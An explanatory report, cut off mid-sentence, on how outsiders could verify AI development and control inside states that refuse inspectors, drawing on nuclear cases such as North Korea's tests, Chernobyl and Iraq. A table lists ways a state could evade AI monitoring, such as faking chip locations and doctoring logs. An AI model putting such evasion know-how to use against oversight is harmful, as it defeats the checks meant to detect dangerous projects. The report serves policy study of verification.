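# Verifying AI development and control inside states that refuse inspection

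## What verification means when a state refuses inspectors

Verification in international politics means finding out whether states keep their promises about weapons and other dangerous technology. Most of the experience comes from nuclear weapons. Inspectors have counted missiles and measured uranium, while satellites and spies have searched for sites that inspectors never saw. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has studied whether similar methods could check compliance with rules on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In their most precise proposals, the suspected state lets outsiders in, or at least lets them attach a device. A closed state, as the term is used here, is one that denies outsiders the access they need to check a given activity, whatever its political system. Such a state allows neither inspectors nor devices, so others have to judge its conduct from satellites,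 sensors, trade records, defectors and spies.

### Monitoring, verification and compliance

Compliance means doing what an agreement requires. Monitoring means gathering information about compliance, whether with cameras, seismometers or human inspectors. Verification is the larger process of gathering that information, analysing it and judging whether the party has complied. These definitions roughly follow *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* adds that governments make the final judgement at the political level, so two governments can disagree about what the same photograph proves.

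The handbook also notes that a verification system cannot legally verify the compliance of a state that never joined the treaty, a point that writing on AI tends to skip. Strictly speaking, much of what outsiders do about closed states is monitoring or intelligence work, and a state that has signed no agreement can hide a project without breaking any. The looser use of "verification" is too common to avoid, and it does little harm if the reader keeps the distinction in mind.

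National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception systems, which it uses to check another state without entering it. UNIDIR notes that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything an intelligence service does, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. The narrow sense is more useful because it separates technical collection from human intelligence, which comes from agents, defectors, whistleblowers and interviews. National technical means include signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic emissions.

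Even satellite monitoring relied on cooperation from the state being watched. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow required each side, on request, to open the roofs of its missile silos for a set time so that the other could count the missiles from space. A state that refuses inspectors does not cooperate in this way.

### Two nuclear traditions

People who apply nuclear history to AI often fail to distinguish between two kinds of verification, as Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)*.

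The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, carries out one kind of verification. It uses accounting, cameras, seals and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under a comprehensive agreement, safeguards apply to all the material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. The agency looks above all for diversion, which its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Unexplained missing material is therefore enough, even if inspectors find no bomb. Inspectors plan around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount one explosive device might take. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

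For decades the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on sites that states had declared. Then, in the early 1990s, undeclared nuclear material and activities were found in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement a state may sign that gives the agency wider information and access, including to undeclared facilities. An undeclared facility is a site that a state should have reported to the verifying body but did not. The agency can also ask for a special inspection, beyond the routine ones, of a place the state has not opened.

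The other tradition is arms control between rivals. The parties usually admit to having the weapons, and they verify numbers, types or tests. Verification is also reciprocal, since a government that wants to inspect the other side's missile plant must expect inspections of its own. Panda and McKeon stress that the methods vary widely, from the very intrusive regime of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the entirely remote sensor network of the nuclear test ban. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that disputes over compliance often depended more on politics than on technique.

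An AI agreement between the United States and China would be a form of arms control, but the search for a secret data centre would resemble the IAEA's search for undeclared nuclear facilities. Neither country has ever been subject to the full version of that search. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which have only "voluntary offer" agreements. Under these agreements, the state lists eligible facilities and the IAEA chooses from them, with the sole objective of detecting whether material is improperly removed from safeguards.

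### Degrees of refusal

States refuse in different ways, and each way leaves outsiders with something different to work from.

A state can decline to join a treaty in the first place. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the IAEA checks only the items specified in its agreements with them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Outsiders have no full declaration from such a state to check, and the state breaks no commitment by withholding one.

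A state can join an agreement and hide activity it was required to declare. Its false declaration helps investigators in one way, because every shipment or soil sample that does not fit the declaration is a lead.

A state can join an inspection agreement and declare its facilities, then refuse to let inspectors in. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has still not let the IAEA see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA therefore knows that the plant exists but cannot check what is in it.

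And it can leave, as North Korea announced in 2003 that it was doing. The inspectors go home, but they keep their old records.

When a state has joined a treaty, its refusal to be inspected is itself evidence that it has broken the treaty. UNIDIR observes that other parties may treat the rejection of a challenge inspection (one that a party demands because it suspects a violation) as an admission of guilt. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that an AI treaty could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation and presume that the state has also committed a substantive one. This would work only on states that had joined such a treaty, and at present no state belongs to one.

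### Misses, false alarms and time

An analyst can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm by reporting one that does not exist. An analyst who requires less evidence before reporting a violation will have fewer misses but more false alarms, and when violations are rare, the false alarms can soon outnumber the correct reports.

Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial sites, one of which hides a forbidden project. A satellite method has a 90 per cent chance of flagging that site and a 2 per cent chance of flagging each of the others. On average it will flag 0.9 sites correctly and about 20 wrongly, so any flagged site has about a 4 per cent chance of hiding the project. If analysts add an independent source with the same error rates and accept only sites that both sources flag, that chance rises to about 67 per cent, but the chance of missing the project also rises, from 10 per cent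 to 19. These figures are invented, and assuming the sources are independent is optimistic, since a government that hides something from satellites will usually hide it from informants as well.

Baker and colleagues argue that a violator trying to avoid detection will pick the least-watched route, so the overall chance of catching it is only as high as the chance on that route, however well the others are watched. They make an exception for a violator that spreads many small breaches over several routes.

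Timing matters as much as accuracy. UNIDIR says that complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary, and that verification should offer a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act. To define "in time" for nuclear material, the IAEA estimates that a state with everything ready needs 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, one to three months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months if it starts from low-enriched uranium. For AI, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for detection before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. That standard is sensible, but nobody has agreed on AI equivalents of the IAEA's figures, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 10 days to make weapon components.

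### What there is to find

A modern AI model begins with training, a very large computation in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months in data centres, buildings full of computers with heavy power supplies and cooling. Running a finished model, called inference, takes few chips for one user but a great many for millions of users or large teams of AI agents.

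Would-be verifiers focus on chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives four reasons: frontier AI requires computing power, large concentrations of it take up space and electricity, outsiders can count it, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so verifiers can't track them in the same way.

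A model's weights are a file, so they are easy to copy. IAEA accounting relies on diverted plutonium being missing from its original location, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. The copy can then run on suitable chips in any country, so even an accurate inventory of data centres may not show who holds which model.

### Existence, use and control

"Could outsiders detect it?" is really three questions when the subject is AI, and the evidence on them is of very unequal quality.

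The question of existence is whether a state has a covert AI project, meaning AI development or use that it hides from others, whether or not a treaty forbids it. This question most resembles nuclear verification, because a big project needs chips, buildings and power. Most research has focused on it. Wasil and colleagues cover only unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training, and leave detecting forbidden deployment to future work.

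Verifying use means determining what an AI system is doing. A deployment is dangerous if it threatens serious harm beyond the state's borders, and it may happen in a known data centre. Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how it is used. They point out that testing a country's public AI products would not be enough, because a disinformation operation or a cyberattack need not run on a public product. They limit their study to activity on thousands of chips over several months, but concede that a frontier model may not need that scale to be dangerous.

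Verifying control means establishing whether the people in charge of the system can still direct, correct or stop it. They may not know this themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models, and that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not reliable enough to satisfy another party. Satellite pictures of a data centre could look the same whether or not its operators had lost control.

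### Which methods survive a refusal

Wasil and colleagues made an early attempt to sort AI verification methods by whose agreement they need. They list ten methods: five that a state can use alone, three kinds of inspection, and two that depend on rules for chip hardware. The table uses their methods and their examples of evasion. The middle column is this report's inference about how much of each method would remain if a closed state refused inspectors.

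| Method | After a refusal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and other remote sensing | Remains | Build underground; pump waste heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Only those who can get word out | Secrecy; a very small staff |
| Energy monitoring | Only what spies can learn about the grid | Mask the demand; build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Records held by exporting countries | Make chips at home; use older chips |
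| Financial intelligence | Transactions that touch foreign banks | Shell companies |
| Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Gone | (Where allowed) hide hardware or code; doctor the logs |
| Chip location tracking and on-chip reporting | Possibly, on imported chips | Alter the chip or its software; fake the location |

Tracking features in chips need the consent of the countries and companies that make the chips, but the country that buys them may have no say. A closed state that depends on imports could therefore end up with monitored hardware it never agreed to. However, a government with good engineers might eventually disable the monitoring, and chips already in circulation lack these features.

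Later classifications offer less to a closed state's neighbours. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, much as the IAEA does. One is to check that declared uses of computing power are what the state says they are, and the other is to check that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They mark only intelligence as perhaps feasible unilaterally, and they call its effectiveness unclear. They treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. A closed state also makes no declarations, so the only task left is to search for undeclared uses.

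Other proposals depend even more on consent. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that needs special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. A Lawfare article explains how cryptography could let one country prove a fact about its AI systems to another without revealing the underlying data, if the two have a treaty. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is fairly hopeful that AI verification could become as manageable as nuclear verification, but the methods it discusses work "given inspection access". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches as a basis for "mutually acceptable arrangements" between Washington and Beijing. These categories are meant for partners,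 and even then the paper says that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

### No treaty yet, and two possible refusers

As of December 2026, no treaty gives any state or international body the right to inspect another state's AI development. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) mention exchanging views on risks and benefits, but not inspections. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The commitment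 is hard to check from outside because it concerns how AI is used.

The United States could refuse inspectors just as China could, though English-language writing on the subject often casts China as the state that would. American companies guard their model weights closely, and a reciprocal inspection regime would send foreign inspectors to them. When Vice President JD Vance was asked whether Washington would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses the remark to illustrate how hard it is for rivals to trust each other's word. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026) notes that after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced the AI dialogue as a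 formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. That is thin evidence of American reluctance, and by September the White House was announcing the dialogue too. But a Chinese analyst trying to work out what an American laboratory is running would face the same three questions and have no more right of entry, though there would be a livelier press to read.

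## Satellites, seismometers and air samples against nuclear programmes

Satellites and other remote sensors keep working after a state refuses inspectors. They detect physical effects that a nuclear programme can reduce but seldom avoid. How much they reveal depends heavily on the activity. Seismometers around the world pick up a bomb test, but a hall full of centrifuges can go unrecognised in satellite images for years.

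### What a nuclear programme gives off

Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms leaves lighter radioactive atoms, called fission products. Many of them barely exist in nature, and their proportions depend on what split and how long ago, so a chemist with a good sample can often tell a bomb from a reactor and estimate a date. An explosion in the open air throws fission products into the wind. An underground explosion traps most of them in the rock, but xenon, a noble gas, hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through cracks. Monitoring stations test the air for four radioactive forms of xenon. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every 5.2 days, so very little remains to detect if the gas stays underground for two months.

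An underground explosion also sends out seismic waves, which no government can stop at its border. Seismologists can usually tell it from an earthquake because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) puts the test-ban network's detection threshold below one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, anywhere in the world. But a tester can muffle the blast by setting it off in a large cavity, and the standard checks for telling explosions from earthquakes have failed on some small or unusually deep explosions.

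Plutonium production is hard to hide because it makes heat. A reactor produces a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. Making 8 kilograms, the IAEA's "significant quantity", therefore takes roughly 9,000 megawatt-days, or a year of running a 25-megawatt reactor. Operators have to release that heat, usually into the air as steam or into a river as warm water, and satellites can detect both. Extracting the plutonium from the spent fuel can also release krypton-85, a radioactive noble gas. But an unfinished reactor gives off no heat, and a builder can leave out the cooling tower, as Syria did.

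Satellites can also photograph excavations, new roads, fences and power lines during construction, but the roof eventually covers the most informative part of the site.

### The first Soviet bomb

The United States began preparing to detect foreign nuclear tests in September 1947, two years before the first one, when Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job. Three squadrons of B-29 weather planes carried scoops holding filter paper, which caught dust from the air on long flights around Japan, Alaska and the North Pole (Physics Today, 1996). The flights were routine by the spring of 1949, according to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents on the case for the National Security Archive.

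The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. On 3 September a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter paper that registered 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter, above the alarm threshold of 50. According to Northrup and Rock's account in the CIA's classified journal, a second filter paper from the same plane registered 153. This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes.

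The air force then sent out 92 special flights in two weeks and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Chemists dated the explosion from the ratios of the fission products, and weather forecasters traced the air masses back across Asia. Plutonium from rainwater the navy had been collecting on Kodiak Island in Alaska later indicated a bomb rather than a reactor accident. Britain flew its own sampling missions after an American warning. Its next routine flight was not due until 14 September, so without the warning it might have missed important evidence.

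The air filters provided nearly all the evidence. Analysts at first found no trace of the explosion in the seismic or acoustic records. They later went back to the acoustic recordings and found weak signals at two stations, which helped them fix the place and time and estimate a yield of about 20 kilotons.

On 9 September the CIA's director could tell President Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, in a report that Foreign Policy later highlighted. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. Moscow, which had not known that the detection system existed, did not admit to a test in its reply and tried to suggest that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. According to Burr, the Soviets later learned from spies at the British Embassy how the Americans had detected the test.

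American analysts had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, and a CIA paper repeated this estimate three days before Truman announced the Soviet test. The filters therefore corrected an error of almost four years, but they could not show how many bombs the Soviet Union had. The air force soon produced an estimate of Soviet striking power that Burr considers largely unrealistic, since Moscow had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951.

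The detection also nearly did not happen. The Pentagon's research board had repeatedly cut the programme's budget, and in mid-September, while the samples were still being analysed, it ordered a stop to further spending. Officials persuaded its chairman to reverse the order. People who cite 1949 as a model for AI tend to omit this. The Modern War Institute also doubts that there will be any equivalent of the paper filters for detecting the first superintelligent AI.

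### North Korea's six tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, and North Korea has not signed it. The CTBTO, the organisation set up to prepare for the treaty, nevertheless runs a network of more than 300 seismic, sound and radiation stations. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the small 2006 explosion, although the network was only 60 per cent operational, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. In 2013 member states had the data before North Korea announced the test.

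The magnitudes in the table are from *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021). The yields are from Lay's *DPRK Nuclear Explosion Yields from Teleseismic Modeling* (2021), and their ranges reflect different assumptions about the rock, not the full uncertainty. The last column is based on *Review of scientific publications on radioxenon signals at IMS stations*, a presentation by Kalinowski, Bourgouin and colleagues on the CTBTO staff.

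| Test | Seismic magnitude | Yield in kilotons | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | 1.4–1.8 | Clear |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 5.0–5.4 | None found |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 13.2–15.5 | Clear, but about eight weeks late |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.82 | 11.2–11.3 | Possible |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.09 | 18.8 (held fixed as the reference) | None found |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 208–250 | Possible |

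The relative yields of North Korea's nuclear tests can be estimated much more accurately than their absolute yields. If North Korea revealed the exact yield of one test, outsiders could accurately calculate the others from it, as the seismologist Steven Gibbons points out in AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019). Without that figure, the uncertainty is about a factor of two. The study he was discussing put the 2017 explosion between 148 and 328 kilotons, while US intelligence reportedly estimated 140. *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test* (Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues, 2019) estimated 160 to 400.

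Estimating the size of a nuclear test from seismic waves is difficult mostly because of geology. Old, cold rock carries the waves better than hot rock, which dampens them, so the same bomb can look larger or smaller depending on where it explodes. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said it suspected that Soviet tests were exceeding a 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists thought the rock in Kazakhstan was carrying the waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, and joint experiments at the two test sites confirmed their method of correcting for the difference. Nobody has been able to do the same in North Korea, where there are few natural earthquakes to learn from and the nearest seismic station that Gaebler and colleagues used was 372 kilometres away.

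Locating a test is easier. Gaebler and colleagues placed the six explosions relative to one another to within 100 metres by comparing the arrival times of their seismic waves. They then determined their absolute positions using satellite radar, which had shown where the ground moved most after the January 2016 test.

Seismic waves establish that there was an explosion, but proof that it was nuclear has to come from radioactive xenon, which is not always detected. A station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected xenon-133 within about two weeks of North Korea's 2006 test, but nobody found any after the 2009 test. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites one estimate that more than 99.9 per cent of the radioactivity stayed underground. The report also raises the possibility of a conventional explosion designed to look nuclear, which would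 have needed thousands of tons of explosive inside a mountain. Specialists generally accept that all six North Korean tests were nuclear, though Gaebler and colleagues concede that definitive proof may be missing.

In 2013, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected radioactive xenon 55 days after North Korea's nuclear test, when only about one part in 1,500 of the original xenon-133 would have remained. CTBTO (2013) said that the detection "could be attributed" to the test, and according to a United Nations account, the CTBTO's experts were still ruling out other sources. Despite the delay, this counts as a clear case because the ratio of two xenon isotopes was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier.

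The evidence for the possible detections is weaker. It comes from later papers that searched old measurements for faint traces. Only 11 of the 132 samples in these searches (some of which concerned the 2013 test) contained abnormal levels of xenon-133, compared with all ten samples behind the original 2006 and 2013 findings. A larger explosion also did not make the gas easier to detect. The smallest test leaked within weeks, while no one has found a leak from the second largest.

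Luck also played a part in 2017, when the wind after North Korea's test would have carried any escaping gas towards a station at Ussuriysk in Russia that was out of operation. South Korea's nuclear regulator did find xenon-133 that month and linked it to the test. Gaebler and colleagues used weather data to trace the air's path backwards and concluded that the gas had more likely come from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, than from the test site.

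North Korea said the 2017 device was a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. Sensor data could not show whether this was true. Britain once got 720 kilotons from a weapon that relied mainly on fission, so even the highest yield estimate for 2017 is compatible with a simpler design.

Kalinowski and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea's announcements of its tests also weaken all six results, because scientists knew which days and which place to examine when they searched months of xenon readings. The seismic detections would have been convincing without the announcements, but the fainter radioactive ones might not have been.

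### Accidents that governments concealed

Nuclear accidents are a better test of detection without an announcement, because the governments responsible had every reason to keep quiet.

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and Moscow told nobody abroad. Two days later, fallout on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, some 1,100 kilometres away. The staff suspected a leak from their own reactor until other places in Sweden also reported raised radiation. The fallout contained caesium-134, which builds up in reactor fuel but which bombs hardly produce, so it came from a reactor accident rather than a weapons test. The wind had been blowing from the south-east, which pointed to the Soviet Union.

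Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and at first got a denial. That evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences admitting the accident. Sweden had detected the radioactivity about two days after the accident, and the admission came less than a day later. Sweden's first warning came partly by chance, because the alarm at Forsmark was meant to check the plant's own workers.

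In late September and early October 2017, laboratories across Europe found ruthenium-106 in their air filters, at levels too low to harm anyone there. Many belonged to the Ring of Five, an informal network that let them compare readings quickly. A damaged reactor would have released iodine and caesium as well. Finding almost only ruthenium suggested that the source was a plant that processes spent fuel, because hot, acidic processing can turn ruthenium into a gas while most other fission products stay behind.

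The scientists then used weather data to work out where the release had come from. In November the French radiation institute put the most likely source between the Volga and the Urals. By 2019 the European network had assembled more than a thousand measurements and traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak reprocessing complex stands. Rosatom, the state nuclear company that runs Mayak, denied any accident there. Russia's weather service had published unusually high readings from near the complex, but a Russian commission suggested that a satellite carrying ruthenium might have burned up in the atmosphere. The IAEA found no record of such a satellite.

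Russia has never accepted responsibility. Denial had few consequences for it, since the cloud harmed nobody abroad and no inspector could visit Mayak. In 1986, by contrast, a Soviet reactor was burning and radioactive rain was falling on neighbouring countries, so the Soviet Union could not have stayed silent for long.

### A visible reactor and an invisible centrifuge hall

Monitoring a plant that runs without accidents or explosions is a different problem, and North Korea's Yongbyon site contains an easy example and a hard one. The easy one is a small reactor that has made plutonium for the country's bombs. For years, a plume from its cooling tower showed when it was running. North Korea demolished the tower in 2008 as part of a disarmament deal, then announced in 2013 that it would restart the reactor. That August, satellite pictures showed steam rising from the turbine building.

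Analysts have since watched for warm water flowing into the river. The IAEA, which has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, reported in 2021 that it had seen no sign of the reactor operating from December 2018 until early July 2021, when the discharge of cooling water resumed. This record is detailed for an agency without access to the site, but it leaves the reactor's exact power uncertain, and therefore also the amount of plutonium produced. North Korea's own declaration of that amount had caused a dispute in the 1990s.

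North Korea's uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon was a hard case for remote monitoring. On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took a group of American visitors to the fuel fabrication site there and showed them a recently completed enrichment plant with 2,000 centrifuges, according to *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010). Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had long believed that North Korea was enriching uranium, but he wrote for the American Physical Society that he was "stunned" by the two halls of machines and the ultramodern control room. Satellites had been photographing Yongbyon for decades and could photograph this building, but not the centrifuges inside it.

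A centrifuge plant gives off very little because it splits no atoms, and so produces no fission products or reactor heat. The machines spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235. The gas is at very low pressure, so a small leak generally draws air in instead of letting uranium out. Any gas that does escape soon reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, and the National Academies describe such emissions as often only traces. Swabs taken inside the building may find these traces, but a plane sampling air outside the border is much less likely to.

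Power use does little to reveal a centrifuge plant either. North Korea told Hecker that its plant could do 8,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. Even at 200 kilowatt-hours per unit, a high estimate for a centrifuge plant, it would use 1.6 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of about 180 kilowatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses. If rearranged to make weapons-grade uranium, the same plant could produce something like 40 kilograms a year, more than one significant quantity. To make one significant quantity of plutonium, the reactor in the earlier calculation gives off over a hundred times as much heat as this plant would.

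### Kangson

The speed of the work at Yongbyon suggested that North Korea had practised at another site, but not where that site was. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Program*, noted that North Korea appeared to have had more success than Iran in less time, and with a more advanced centrifuge.

In 2018, open-source analysts identified a large hall at Kangson, on the edge of Pyongyang, as a suspected enrichment plant. American intelligence had reportedly been watching it for years. Satellite images showed a security wall and traffic at the site, which fit enrichment but also many other uses. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued in 2020 that the site looked more like a workshop making centrifuge parts.

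In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges but did not say where they were taken. The IAEA judged the pictures consistent with the main building at Kangson and a newly built annex. Outsiders relying on public imagery had by then argued for six years about what was under the main building's roof, though classified sensors may have shown more. North Korea supplied the best public evidence on both of its known centrifuge sites, once by inviting visitors and once by publishing photographs.

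The IAEA has considered wide-area environmental sampling as a way to find a plant when there is no suspected location. This means collecting air, water, soil and vegetation over regions of up to thousands of square kilometres. The agency judged this too expensive in 1999. The National Academies add that tracing a particle back from a single collection point can leave an enormous area to search, and that a state can refuse access to the most useful collection points. A closed state would presumably refuse access to all of them.

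Remote sensors are best at detecting sudden events and large, hot sites, and poor at finding small plants that run quietly. They also reveal little about a plant's purpose. The light-water reactor that Hecker saw under construction in 2010 could supply electricity, as his hosts said, but it could also make plutonium. The centrifuges next door could enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs, depending on how the operators connected the pipes and how long they ran the machines. Satellites cannot show either of those things, or what the government plans to do with the product.

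## Nuclear inspections under obstruction in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

An inspector can swab the wall of a centrifuge hall, weigh a cylinder of uranium and read the operators' notebooks. Governments with something to hide know this, but few have barred inspectors outright. Iraq, North Korea and Iran all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let IAEA inspectors into some buildings, but delayed or refused access to others. These cases show how much inspectors can learn when a government grants access reluctantly.

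### Iraq's hidden programme

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq about twice a year to check the fuel of two research reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. None was missing at any check, including one in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. But the inspectors saw only the buildings Iraq had declared, and elsewhere on the same site Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment.

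The IAEA was doing what its members had asked. For about two decades it reported every year that nobody had diverted any declared material, with three exceptions in the early 1980s.

Iraq had also chosen an enrichment method that few people were watching for. Its engineers built calutrons, machines that shoot electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb, then dropped the method as too expensive and published much of the technology. Western officials trying to stop sales of centrifuge parts had little reason to worry about large magnets. At Tarmiya, the biggest calutron plant, Iraq buried the power cables and left out the usual security fence, so satellite analysts had less to notice.

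After invading Kuwait, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and build one bomb. Inspectors came only about every six months, so the engineers could hope to do the work between visits. The war stopped them in January 1991, and outsiders did not learn of the plan until 1995.

### Inspections without limits

In April 1991 the UN Security Council made Iraq accept inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. The IAEA and a new UN commission could go anywhere in the country and remove or destroy any part of a nuclear weapons programme they found. Iraq did not mention an enrichment programme in its first declarations.

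The calutrons came to light within three months. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described them to American officials, and swabs that inspectors took at Tuwaitha did not fit Iraq's account. American satellites then photographed crews moving huge metal discs. Inspectors went to a barracks to see the discs, but Iraqi officers kept them out until the discs had gone. On 28 June 1991, at a military site near Fallujah, the inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying the equipment and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme.

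Iraq still denied having tried to build a bomb. In September an inspection team searched offices in Baghdad and found the nuclear programme's papers, including a progress report on weapon design. When the inspectors refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi troops held them in a car park for four days. The documents led inspectors to Al Atheer, which Iraq had presented as a materials research centre but its scientists had intended for weapons work. Inspectors had the site demolished in 1992.

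The crash programme stayed secret until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to talk, so it led inspectors to a chicken farm and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, which it blamed him for hiding.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. By then the IAEA had removed the last weapon-usable material and destroyed the enrichment plants. It reported in the late 1990s that it saw no sign that Iraq could still produce such material in meaningful amounts. The United States later believed, mistakenly, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

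None of the methods would have achieved this alone. The defector knew about the magnets but could not prove it, and the satellite pictures showed discs that could have been many things. Inspectors could turn both into evidence because they had the right to drive to a new site the same day. They had that right because Iraq had lost a war and could not freely sell its oil until it complied. Even so, for more than four years Iraq hid a plan to build a bomb with inspected fuel.

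### The Additional Protocol

Time's *Bomb Brigades*, an article on the later dispute with North Korea, treated Iraq as an embarrassment that the IAEA hoped not to repeat. In 1992 the agency's board first reaffirmed that the IAEA already had the power to demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. It also changed a rule known as Code 3.1, which had let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant to describe the plant to the IAEA. The revised rule requires the state to do so as soon as it decides to build.

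Other changes needed new consent from each state and became the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. A state that signs it has to report its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel and its workshops for centrifuge parts, even if they hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places beyond the usual measuring points, normally with 24 hours' notice, or with as little as two hours when they are already on the site. They can also take environmental samples there.

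The protocol would have made Iraq's programme much harder to hide at Tuwaitha, because inspectors could have asked to see buildings next to the ones they inspected. But it does not let them search at will, as they did in Iraq after the war. They need a reason for most visits outside declared nuclear sites, and the state may shield sensitive equipment from view.

### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the government submitted its initial report on 4 May. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, little more than one per cent of a significant quantity. It told the IAEA that the plutonium and the leftover solutions came from a single campaign in 1990 at the Radiochemical Laboratory in Yongbyon, a plant built for reprocessing, which means dissolving spent reactor fuel and extracting the plutonium.

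Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste and wiped surfaces inside the laboratory. Their analysts could then work out when North Korea had done the reprocessing. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing takes the americium out, so freshly separated plutonium starts with almost none. After *t* years, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom is close to

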